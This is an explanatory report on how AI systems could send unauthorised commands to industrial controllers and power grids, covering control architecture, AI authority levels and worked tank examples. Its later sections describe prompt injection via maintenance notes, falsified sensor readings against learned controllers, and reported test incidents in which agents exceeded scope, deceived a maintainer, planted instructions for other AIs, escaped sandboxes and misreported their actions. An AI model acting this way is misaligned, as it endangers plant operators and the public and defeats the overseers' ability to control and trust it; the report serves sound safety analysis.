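# AI-issued commands in industrial control systems and power grids

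## Industrial control systems and what counts as an unauthorised command

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of controllers, networks and operator stations that runs one industrial process or network, such as a power station, a water works or a section of the electricity grid. It is a type of operational technology (OT), which covers all hardware and software that monitors and controls physical processes, including the heating in an office block. Engineers distinguish OT from information technology (IT), the computers that handle a company's documents, e-mail and accounts. A wrong instruction in OT has a physical effect, such as shutting a valve or opening a breaker that cuts power to a street, whereas one in IT usually damages data or delays business.

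Commands in industrial control systems mostly travel as messages over a network. The sender may be a person at a screen, a conventional program or, more recently, an AI system. An AI system that can send these messages can do physical harm without a robot body or a human accomplice.

### From sensor to valve

The basic unit of industrial control is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as a circuit of sensor, controller and actuator. In a water tank that should stay half full, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint, the value an operator has set (here 50%), then calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, the part that moves, such as a valve, a motor or, on the grid, a circuit breaker. The valve opens a little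 further, the level falls, and the next reading starts the cycle again. One common rule for calculating the correction, proportional-integral-derivative control, adds together three terms based on the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing.

Engineers can stack control loops so that the output of one becomes the setpoint of the loop below it. NIST gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes. People choose the setpoints and limits and then monitor the system, but they don't approve individual cycles.

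The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves, motors or breakers. Operators monitor and adjust its work through a screen called a human-machine interface. Where equipment is spread over many sites, as on a pipeline, operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software, which gathers readings in a control centre and sends commands back to the sites. In one layout that NIST describes, the control centre polls each site at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send it new setpoints.

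The company that runs a transmission grid adds a layer of software above SCADA, called the energy management system. It estimates the state of the whole network from incoming readings, calculates what would happen if a given line or generator failed, and adjusts the output of power stations to keep supply matched to demand. A wrong command from this system can reach far more equipment than one from a single PLC.

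Other equipment protects the system when something goes wrong. A protective relay detects an electrical fault and opens a circuit breaker. According to NIST, most such devices have their own local programming, so they can act without direct instructions from the control centre. A safety instrumented system (SIS) does a similar job in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. It uses separate sensors, logic and valves or switches to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is passed. Its reliability depends on how engineers rate and combine its parts, and on how separate it is from the ordinary controls. Designers used to isolate the two completely, but NIST notes that some modern products let them communicate, or put both in one device from one vendor. This gives operators better information but reduces the isolation that makes an SIS useful.

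### How plants came to share networks with offices

The Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University drew up in the early 1990s, is the usual map of this equipment. It sorts a company's machines into six levels by function. The descriptions below follow SANS Institute's *The Purdue Model and Best Practices for Secure ICS Architectures* and joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC. The water-works examples are illustrations.

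| Level | Name | What sits there | In a water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Sensors and actuators | The tank's level sensor and outlet valve |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | The PLC that runs the tank |
| 2 | Local supervisory | Operator screens and SCADA for one process or line | The screen for one treatment line |
| 3 | Site-wide supervisory | Support systems for a whole site, and databases of past readings | The records of the whole works |
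| 4 | Business networks | Office IT at the site | Staff computers and e-mail |
| 5 | Enterprise networks | Corporate services | The company's data centre |

AI already has uses at most of these levels. From Level 5 down to Level 0, devices have increasingly direct access to the process and fewer security features of their own, so they depend on the higher-numbered levels for protection. Companies most heavily guard the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, where OT meets IT.

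For a long time, many plants kept their control networks separate from their office networks, a separation engineers called an air gap. The plants used specialised hardware and proprietary protocols (the agreed formats in which machines exchange messages). Companies closed the gap for commercial reasons. According to the SANS Institute, remote connections lower labour costs and response times, and head offices wanted plant data for billing, trend analysis and optimisation. Cheap, standard office network equipment was also replacing the proprietary kind, as NIST recounts, which made the networks easy to join. Firewalls now usually separate the two, often with a buffer network between them so that no message passes directly from one to the other.

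Practitioners disagree about whether the Purdue model still describes a modern plant. Garton (2019), writing from the pipeline industry, treats it as the baseline for segmenting control networks from corporate networks and the internet. The SANS Institute teaches the model but stresses that its creators never intended it as a security design. At a 2019 industry debate, Brad Hegrat argued that "convergence killed it", while Joel Langill granted that the network architecture was probably dead but wanted to keep the idea of layers. The layers are still useful for describing where a command came from and how many boundaries it crossed, but they are a poor guide to which systems can reach which others in a particular plant. For example, CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) identifies login credentials shared between office and plant as one way intruders cross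 from one to the other, and a diagram of levels does not show shared credentials.

### A valid command can still be unauthorised

Many industrial devices check that a message follows the protocol and names a function the device has, but they do not check who sent it. A PLC that works this way will close a valve in response to any correctly formed message instructing it to.

In guidance from February 2026, quoted by MeriTalk, CISA wrote that many operators still use old industrial protocols that "lack basic authentication and integrity checks". An authentication check establishes who sent a message, and an integrity check establishes that nobody altered it on the way. Without these checks, according to the summary of the guidance in Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, someone with access to the plant network can impersonate a device, issue commands or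 change messages in transit undetected.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Communication Authenticity* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, recommends verifying messages with message authentication codes or digital signatures. With an authentication code, sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender attaches a short code computed from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. Secure versions of the common industrial protocols have offered this kind of protection for more than twenty years.

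Operators have been slow to adopt protocols that authenticate the sender, for understandable reasons. Industrial News' *CISA flags OT comms barriers for operators* (2026) reports that the cost, complexity and operational risk all fall on the operator. Some protection messages on the grid have to arrive within about 3 milliseconds, so any added processing could delay them too much. Old equipment may also lack the computing power. NIST puts its service life at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, against three to five for office IT, and a plant may have to schedule an outage weeks ahead to make any change. Devices that cannot tell one sender from another will therefore stay in use for many years.

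An unauthorised command is an instruction to equipment that the responsible operator neither gave nor delegated, even if the system accepts it as valid. The definition must depend on the operator because even perfect authentication proves only which machine or account sent a message, not whether the person responsible for the plant wanted it sent.

That is broader than the usual security definition, which assumes an attacker. MITRE ATT&CK's *Unauthorized Message* (2026) describes a message that is "structurally valid" but comes from outside the documented set of legitimate senders. A message from a stranger's laptop on the plant network fits this description. One from an intruder using an operator's stolen login may not. Messages from an AI agent (an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with software tools) don't fit if plant staff connected the agent themselves, because they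 always come from an approved source. The entry's rule for raising an alarm is more discriminating. It depends on whether an authorised person was responsible for the action for that target and function, and whether the action matches an approved change or maintenance window. A companion entry on command messages adds another useful sign, a command that arrives without the logical preconditions that normally trigger it.

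Delegation complicates the definition. The tank's controller may move its valve thousands of times a day without anyone explicitly approving each move, but every move is authorised because the operator delegated them all by choosing the setpoint. If the operator then allows an AI system to choose any setpoint between 40% and 60%, a choice of 55% is authorised even if it turns out to be a bad idea. A choice of 95% would be unauthorised, even though it comes from the same approved machine and the PLC accepts it. If nobody wrote the range down, it may be impossible to say whether 70% is authorised.

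The definition also excludes some harmful commands. An operator who shuts a valve because of a false reading has still given the command. NIST lists this separately among possible incidents, as inaccurate information that causes operators to take inappropriate action.

### A tank with its outlet closed

How much an unauthorised command matters depends heavily on how long people have to undo it. For example, a 100 m³ tank is half full, with water flowing in and out at 20 litres a second. If a command closes the outlet, water accumulates at 20 litres a second, because the upstream pump keeps running regardless of the tank's level.

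At 20 litres per second, the remaining 50,000 litres of space fill in 2,500 seconds, so the tank overflows after about 42 minutes. A switch at the 90% mark acts once 40,000 litres have come in, after 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. If the switch stops the pump, nothing spills, but if it only sounds an alarm, staff have 500 seconds, a little over eight minutes, before the tank overflows.

Normally, someone would notice much sooner. An alarm set at 60% would sound after 500 seconds, leaving another 33 minutes before the overflow. The operator would reopen the outlet from the screen, and the incident would be logged without further consequence.

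Loss of view means that operators can no longer see the true state of the process. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of View* (2020) uses the term only for a lasting loss that someone has to repair on site, for instance with a restart. The catalogue calls a temporary interruption "denial of view" and false readings "manipulation of view". For the tank, a level display stuck at 50% is worse than a blank one, because a blank screen at least prompts the operator to phone someone. If the display is stuck and the 60% alarm relies on the same false reading, the first sign of trouble comes from the switch at 33 minutes, or from water on the ground at 42 minutes.

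In the opposite case, loss of control, operators can see what is happening but cannot change it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Control* (2020) describes a sustained condition in which operators cannot issue any commands, even after the interference has stopped. Here the operator hears the 60% alarm, tries to reopen the outlet and gets no response. Someone has to drive out and turn a valve by hand, and if the drive takes half an hour, they arrive with about three minutes to spare.

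Operators can lose the ability to monitor equipment and the ability to control it at the same time. MITRE ATT&CK records that this happened to US water utilities in 2026, when intruders locked staff out of their own controllers. The affected equipment included water towers. The catalogue lists no standard detection method for either loss.

With both gone, the tank depends on the switch. If the switch has its own sensor and its own wiring to the pump, it works regardless of what the screen shows or what the PLC has received. If its signal runs through the PLC that closed the outlet, the sender of the first command may be able to disable the switch with a second. MITRE ATT&CK calls the compromise of such protective functions "loss of safety".

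Forty-two minutes is a generous margin, and doubling the flow would halve every figure. Some industrial processes run so fast that people may be unable to meet the timing requirements reliably and automatic controllers are needed, a point NIST makes about control timing in general. A protective relay on the grid acts in a fraction of a second. A person standing by to intervene cannot stop a command that does its damage that quickly, so the protection has to be in place beforehand.

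### Terminal hazards and the scale of harm

This report uses "terminal hazard" to mean the last link in a chain of AI failures, where a digital error becomes direct physical harm. The definition is the report's own and does not come from a safety standard. For example, an AI system might misread its task, choose an out-of-range setpoint and send it to a programmable logic controller (PLC) that accepts it. At that point the error is still only information, and a person or a device could cancel the command. If a tank then overflows, the overflow is the terminal hazard. "Terminal" refers to the hazard's place at the end of the chain and does not by itself mean human extinction.

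Physical harm can be local, regional or global, and arguments about AI and infrastructure often conflate these scales. Local harm, such as a flooded pump room, a wrecked machine or an injured worker, stays at one site and its surroundings, though it can be fatal. In a regional disaster, people across a city, province or country simultaneously lose something they depend on. A global catastrophe does severe damage on several continents and threatens a large part of humanity.

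Local harm becomes regional when something spreads the damage, and the best-known way this happens is through the power grid. NIST describes a hypothetical case in which the communications link of a transmission grid's SCADA system fails. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance sets off a cascade of failures across the grid, and the blackout may then affect the refineries, pipelines and water treatment works that depend on it for electricity. The case involves no malicious command. For the harm to become global, unconnected grids would have to fail at about the same time and stay down long enough for the lack of power to kill people on a large scale.

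## How much control AI systems are given over plants and grids

Operators allow some AI systems only to read sensor data and let others move valves directly. The table below sorts these systems into five levels of authority, using the half-full water tank as the example.

| Authority | What the AI does with the tank | What it can physically change |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | Flags that the level is rising unusually fast | Nothing |
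| Advises | Suggests that the operator check the outlet valve | Nothing, unless a person acts on the advice |
| Proposes | Prepares a command to open the outlet, which the operator accepts or rejects | One valve, once per approval |
| Adjusts within limits | Picks any setpoint from 40% to 60%, as often as conditions change | The level, within that range |
| Acts without approval or fixed limits | Rewrites the PLC's program, including any rule in it that stops the pump at 90% | Anything the PLC controls |

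An AI system that only reads data or gives advice can still contribute to an accident, for instance by missing a fault that staff relied on it to catch. But its output can't change how equipment runs unless a person acts on it.

The network level at which an AI system runs is a better guide to the kind of AI it is than to how much authority it has. In December 2025 CISA and ASD's ACSC, with agencies from five other countries, published a table of established and potential AI uses at each level of the Purdue model. At Level 0, field devices supply data for training models. At Level 1, some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. At Level 2, models search SCADA data for early signs of faulty equipment and alert operators. At Level 3, they predict when machines will need maintenance or recommend actions to operators.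 At Levels 4 and 5, companies typically use large language models to streamline business processes, sometimes with data exported from the plant. Other AI tools at these levels compare plant and office data to find faults and intruders.

Most of these uses involve reading or advising. Some plants have already gone further.

### Advice in the control room

Control rooms produce more information than people can read. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, gives the example of 1,000 alarms an hour. The laboratory's research assistant, eGridGPT, combines language models with grid simulations to interpret data and recommend actions. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a related tool that interprets SCADA alarms with an AI model that runs on the operator's own premises.

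The California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, uses AI agents daily. It also coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, and there it receives more than 500 new requests a day to take generating equipment out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. Analysts spend around 40 hours reviewing the requests for each day of outages. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that the agents now go through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. They check the modelling and market impact, compare each request with past outages and flag anomalies for the reviewers, who make the final decisions. The agents can't open a breaker, but a reviewer who trusts a bad assessment could approve an outage on a day when the grid needs the equipment.

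Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, the company that built the system with the California ISO. His figures cover speed, and he gives none for how many risky requests the agents miss. He also describes a more ambitious design from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in which agents would follow a human operator's steps. They would look for overloaded lines, check generator setpoints, recommend an action and then recalculate what would happen if another piece of equipment failed.

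Other vendors are selling the same idea to the companies that run local distribution grids. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an agent that runs studies across a control room's separate software tools and briefs the operator, who would otherwise have to set up and interpret each study by hand.

### From proposals to direct control

Software can propose specific commands without using AI. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes programs that work out which breakers to open or close to relieve a congested grid, and then inform the operator. The laboratory rates the technology's readiness at 9 out of 9. Agents that learn the same job by reinforcement learning are still prototypes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and learns which to choose by receiving a numerical reward for good results.

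Reinforcement learning is now used routinely in the chemical industry. In the best-documented case, the model began by proposing valve settings for operators to review. At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a distillation column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed to balance the two. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the owner, now called ENEOS Materials, and the control-system maker Yokogawa automated these adjustments. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained a model on it and checked the model's behaviour against what they knew of the process. For six months, operators reviewed the model's proposed settings and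 typed the ones they accepted into the control system.

The engineers let the model set the valves directly only after that, and they kept it within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic rules that block or stop an unsafe action) stayed active, and operators could switch the AI off.

The first test of direct control ran for 840 hours in early 2022, and Yokogawa (2022) announced it as a world first. No operator had to take over, and the column made no substandard product. Yokogawa (2023) reports that over the following year the model kept working through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used 40% less steam than manual control. ENEOS formally adopted it in March 2023. Control Global says the model has been in routine production for more than four years and reports no model-related problems. That count must start with the 2022 test.

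All of these results come from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The 40% saving applies only to the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, not to the whole plant's consumption. ENEOS chose a column where conventional control fell short, so a process that already runs well on ordinary controllers would probably gain less. Still, a real plant has run this way for years. The model's settings go to the distributed control system, the controllers and operator stations that run the plant. The joint guidance puts such systems at Level 2, where its table of AI uses lists only analysis and alerts.

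Aramco has since applied the same algorithm to a more hazardous process. At its Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents directly control the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili*, 2025). These agents are trained controllers, not chatbot-style assistants with software tools. Yokogawa again trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports that, in early results, the unit used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. The companies were still evaluating the system when they published these figures.

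The clearest case of AI control on a power grid is at Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission network. When generation and consumption differ, Swissgrid uses "control energy", extra or reduced output that suppliers have offered in advance. Steiner writes in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, a post on the company's blog, that Swissgrid's AI tool began as decision support. Control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time, and the company brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Between January and May 2025, the team turned the tool into an autopilot. It now forecasts the imbalance, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, while operators regularly check the results.

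Swissgrid's descriptions differ on how much authority the tool has. Its project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, and Steiner both describe activation as fully automatic, but its *Annual Report 2025* describes a tool that makes recommendations. The report covers the year of the changeover, which may explain the older wording. If activation is automatic, the autopilot falls somewhere between the last two rows of the table. It can only activate power that suppliers have offered, but neither the project page nor Steiner mentions a limit on how much it may activate without a person's approval.

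Letting AI rewrite control logic without supervision still seems to be only a plan. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for a company that builds industrial control systems, write in *Agentic AI in OT* (2026) that most industrial agents still only monitor equipment and notify people. They expect that agents will next test new control logic in simulations, and that engineers will review it before it reaches real equipment. They consider agents that update the logic in real time without human approval a longer-term prospect. Even then, they expect people to keep overseeing hazardous processes, because a model that works well in normal conditions can fail under extreme physical conditions.

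### Authority that nobody explicitly granted

The operator at Yokkaichi knowingly handed over control, and took months to do so. A plant can also acquire AI through routine purchases. The joint guidance warns that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. Current examples include models that predict how a grid's frequency will behave. The agencies expect devices to become more sophisticated, with AI that can help with engineering and modify control.

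In February 2023 Yokogawa launched a service that puts its reinforcement-learning AI on edge controllers, small industrial computers installed close to the equipment. A customer who buys such a service knows that it controls something, but an AI feature that arrives as part of a larger product is harder to account for. If the vendor discloses little, according to the guidance, the buyer may not know that the AI makes outside connections or changes the way engineers normally work on the system. The plant could then have an AI system with the authority to adjust equipment, even though no one on its staff had decided to give it that authority.

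AI can also reach plant equipment through an employee's computer. An engineer might install an AI agent on a laptop to summarise logs or write reports, and use the same laptop to log in to SCADA screens and maintenance systems. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT* points out that the agent works within the engineer's logged-in session and so has the engineer's access. If the engineer can change a setpoint, the agent may be able to too, though nobody connected it to the plant on purpose.

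The article is an opinion piece, and its two scenarios are invented. In one, an agent asked to speed up a laptop deletes production records from a shared drive. In the other, a technician follows an agent's advice to remove a software update and reopens a security hole. Neither scenario involves a command to equipment. But Krans and Idzikowski write that engineers and operators are already experimenting with AI tools on their own, often without clear rules on how the tools may interact with critical systems. It is unknown how often such tools have a live connection to a controller.

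### Why operators want AI, and how many use it

Operators mainly argue that the available staff can no longer keep up with the work. Khuhro cites the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research body, as saying that control-room staff face more data and more scenarios than before, often with less experience of unusual conditions. Steiner goes further, claiming that choosing control energy in real time in Switzerland is too complex for a person to analyse. ENEOS's production-technology director mentions the retirement of experienced staff who kept plants safe, and Yokogawa adds that removing manual inputs helps prevent human error.

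The AI's effect on costs is hard to isolate. Swissgrid (2026) reports that its procurement costs fell from CHF 684.5 million in 2024 to CHF 462.6 million in 2025, and credits mainly better procurement and the autopilot together. The annual report puts the autopilot's savings at "tens of millions of francs", while Swissinfo gives €20 million, which would be less than a tenth of the drop.

Operators' workload is a convincing reason to use AI tools that sort alarms or check outage requests, but it is harder to reconcile with relying on human approval as a safeguard. An operator who has no time to analyse the data has little time to check a proposal based on it, so approval can become a formality or a bottleneck. Swissgrid's staff barely used the tool while it depended on their attention, and the company eventually automated it. The joint guidance instead recommends limiting AI's active control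 of equipment by default when no person is in the loop.

Adoption figures vary widely because the surveys measure different things:

- Eurostat found that 19.95% of EU businesses with at least 10 employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, as Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports. This covers every use, including office chatbots.
- Cisco's *Industrial AI Moves into Physical Operations* (2026) puts the share of industrial organisations using AI in live operations at 61%, with 20% reporting mature deployments at scale. Cisco (2026) based this on a survey of more than 1,000 OT decision-makers in 19 countries.
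- Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) covers only AI for OT cybersecurity. In that survey, 7.9% of respondents had deployed AI for several security functions and 5.0% had AI agents in production.

Cisco's figure comes closest to measuring AI use in plants, but it counts a camera that inspects products the same as a model that sets valves. Cisco sells networking equipment to these industries, and two security vendors and a trade publication sponsored the Nozomi survey, so all of them benefit from interest in industrial AI. None of the three surveys reports how many plants let AI change a setpoint. Many operators may not know whether their own sites allow it, since only 11.9% of respondents to the Nozomi survey had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operations.

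## How an AI system comes to issue a command nobody authorised

An AI system with access to plant equipment can send an unauthorised command without being told to. It may make a mistake, act on false information someone has fed it, or exceed its authority to complete its task. The table gives an example of each using the half-full water tank, assuming the operator lets the AI choose any setpoint from 40% to 60%.

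| Route | What goes in | What the AI does | What reaches the tank | Where the chain can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | True readings and a proper request | Invents a figure for the highest safe level | A setpoint of 95% | A limit in the PLC that rejects anything above 60% |
| Manipulation | A false level reading, or an instruction hidden in a maintenance note | Keeps filling, or obeys the note | A command that runs the pump too long or closes the outlet | A switch with its own sensor that stops the pump at 90% |
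| Overreach | A proper request, and access to more equipment than the job needs | Removes an obstacle that nobody asked it to touch | A command that disables the 90% switch | A login that cannot change the switch |

Attackers who direct an AI against a plant are a different case, because the AI is then doing what its user wants.

### Errors

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. CISA and ASD's ACSC call this model drift and say it happens when the input data differs from the training data, for instance after a change to the production process.

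Suppose a model sets the tank's outlet valve from a forecast of demand. It has learned that a half-open valve lets out 20 litres a second. Over the years, scale narrows the pipe, and the same setting now lets out only 15. Water still enters at 20 litres a second, so the tank gains 5 litres every second and its 50,000 litres of free space fill in about 2 hours 47 minutes. An ordinary control loop would correct for the scale because it adjusts the valve in response to the tank's level.

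A learned controller that reads the level can do the same, as long as conditions stay close to those in its training. The model at the Yokkaichi chemical plant handled seasonal temperature changes, which engineers can foresee and train for, but they may not foresee a fault such as a blocked pipe.

Drift mostly produces bad commands rather than unauthorised ones, because the model's commands usually stay within the range the operator delegated to it. A fixed limit in the controller can reject commands outside that range, but not bad ones within it.

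Language models are also prone to hallucination, which means producing plausible but false statements. An agent preparing the tank for a dry weekend might need the highest safe level, fail to find it in the plant's manual and invent a figure of 95%. A PLC that accepts any setpoint from 0% to 100% will accept 95%. If a person has to approve the change, the agent's explanation may cite the same invented limit, so the reviewer will catch the error only by looking up the real limit. CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They add that it can be hard to work out how a model reached its answer, which slows recovery after a mistake.

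An AI system can also do damage while testing its work. Programmers often run unfinished code, see it fail and try again, but a failed run may destroy a controller. In September 2026 the security company Forescout published an experiment in which researchers used Anthropic's Claude models to adapt an existing attack to a different type of PLC, working on a test controller. The models followed a series of false leads, and the researchers had to steer them back.

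Once the adapted attack worked, the researchers asked Claude to extend it. Claude wrote increasingly complex programs and tried them on the live controller. One program wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and permanently disabled it. Forescout notes that the AI destroyed the device while doing what the researchers asked. The researchers had no debugger, a tool that shows what is happening inside a device as it runs, and Forescout thinks one would have made the failed tests easier to diagnose.

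Forescout concludes that an authorised agent taking the wrong action on a physical system is a more immediate risk than an agent deciding on its own to attack a controller. One broken PLC is weak evidence for that comparison, and Forescout sells security products for this kind of equipment. The task was also unusual, since a model that adjusts setpoints has no reason to write to a controller's memory. But an agent helping an engineer repair control software could have a legitimate reason to do so and make the same mistake. The error broke a test device, but in a water works it would have disabled a controller in use. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to try AI systems on dedicated test equipment before using them in production.

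### False instructions and false readings

In a prompt injection attack, someone tries to give a language model orders by writing them in a document it will read. This can work because the model receives both its user's request and the document as text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat only the request as an instruction.

At the water works, an agent might summarise maintenance notes, one of which contains an instruction for any AI assistant to close the tank's outlet. If the agent obeys and has the necessary access, the PLC receives a correctly formed command from an approved source, so authentication would not stop it. The outlet stays open if the agent can read notes but cannot send commands, or if a separate check blocks the command because no approved work requires it.

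Developers train their models to resist such instructions. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but this is the company's own assessment and does not mean the model is immune.

Training a model to resist prompt injection may also have side effects. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After a reset of its context (the text a model is working from), an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing e-mail to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that this training caused the behaviour, but is uncertain.

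The learned controllers at Yokkaichi and at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant take in process readings rather than documents, so false readings can affect them but a planted sentence cannot.

Suppose an operator tells a controller to fill the tank to 80% and then stop the pump. The outlet is closed and water enters at 20 litres a second. Filling the tank from 50% to 80% needs 30,000 litres and should take 25 minutes. But someone has altered the level readings so that the controller receives four-fifths of the true value.

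| Time since the pump started | True level | Level the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 50% | 40% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 64% |
| About 33 minutes | 90% | 72% |
| About 42 minutes | 100% | 80% |

The controller stops the pump when the reading reaches 80%. If readings are 20% low, the tank is completely full by then. With readings 25% low, a full tank would show as 75%, so the reading would never reach 80% and the pump would keep running as the tank overflowed.

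A limit on the setpoint does not help here, because the setpoint is correct. As with a stuck level display, an alarm that relies on the same reading does not sound, but a switch with its own sensor still works.

Comparing the level with a flow meter can also expose the false reading. In the first 25 minutes, the meter records 30,000 litres, enough to raise the level by 30 percentage points, but the reported level rises by only 24. The comparison does not expose the error if every reading is 20 percentage points too low. The tank still fills completely, but the reported level rises from 30% to 60% in those 25 minutes, matching the meter. The only clue would be the sudden drop from 50% to 30% when the readings first went wrong, and there would be no sudden drop if the sensor lost accuracy gradually.

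Whether the controller's command was unauthorised is debatable. The operator told the controller to fill to 80% and never agreed to 100%, but the controller followed that instruction based on the readings it had. Either way, whoever altered the readings controlled the result without sending any commands to the pump.

An ordinary controller would fill the tank in the same way. Machine learning matters more when someone uses it to design the false readings. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how a model trained on a plant's own data could generate readings that cause the control system to make damaging adjustments. The same approach could hide an attack from software that looks for anomalies.

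Researchers have also studied attacks on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In one type, the attacker falsifies the input only when the controller strongly prefers one action over the others, so a few false values can do a lot of harm. In another, the attacker uses a second model to predict how the process will develop, then feeds the controller a series of false inputs that lead it to a state the attacker has chosen. Both would be harder to spot than a level reading that is always 20% low. They also require more of the attacker, who must be able to change the controller's inputs and predict how it will respond.

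### Agents that go beyond their task

An AI system can overreach even when its inputs are accurate and its calculations are correct. Suppose the water works asks an agent to reduce the number of high-level alarms from the tank. The staff expect it to choose steadier setpoints, but the agent finds that it can also change the alarm's threshold, and raises it from 60% to 95%. The alarms stop, so the agent has succeeded by the measure it was given, but operators have lost most of their warning time.

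The evidence that agents behave like this comes mainly from cybersecurity tests. The most detailed account is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. It covers an exercise in July 2026 in which agents had to break into a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

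Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI created some of the conditions itself. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but nobody told the agents how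 they were allowed to use the internet.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. Open access explains how the agents reached the internet, but it explains the fake identities less convincingly, because nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task.

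One agent also planted instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. An agent that exceeds its task can therefore become a source of prompt injection for other systems.

OpenAI had a more serious incident the same month. Agents it was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to find answers to the test. Das and Aryan, in *OpenAI's rogue AI agent signals new phase in cybersecurity risks*, quote OpenAI as saying that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks. It later called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

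At Anthropic, a configuration error left a third-party test environment connected to the open internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

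Nobody can tell from these incidents how often agents overreach, because the number of comparable runs that passed without trouble is unknown. AISI has measured the rate in its cybersecurity evaluations, counting any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such actions in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The models often failed to admit what they had done when AISI questioned them afterwards. Investigators at a plant would therefore not be able to rely on an agent's own account of an incident.

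AISI published a more specific test on 28 September 2026. It placed models in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off and no connection to the real internet. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

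Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, whereas the two older models never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra did better than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security vendor Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In an OpenAI simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving the less favourable independent findings out of its launch announcement.

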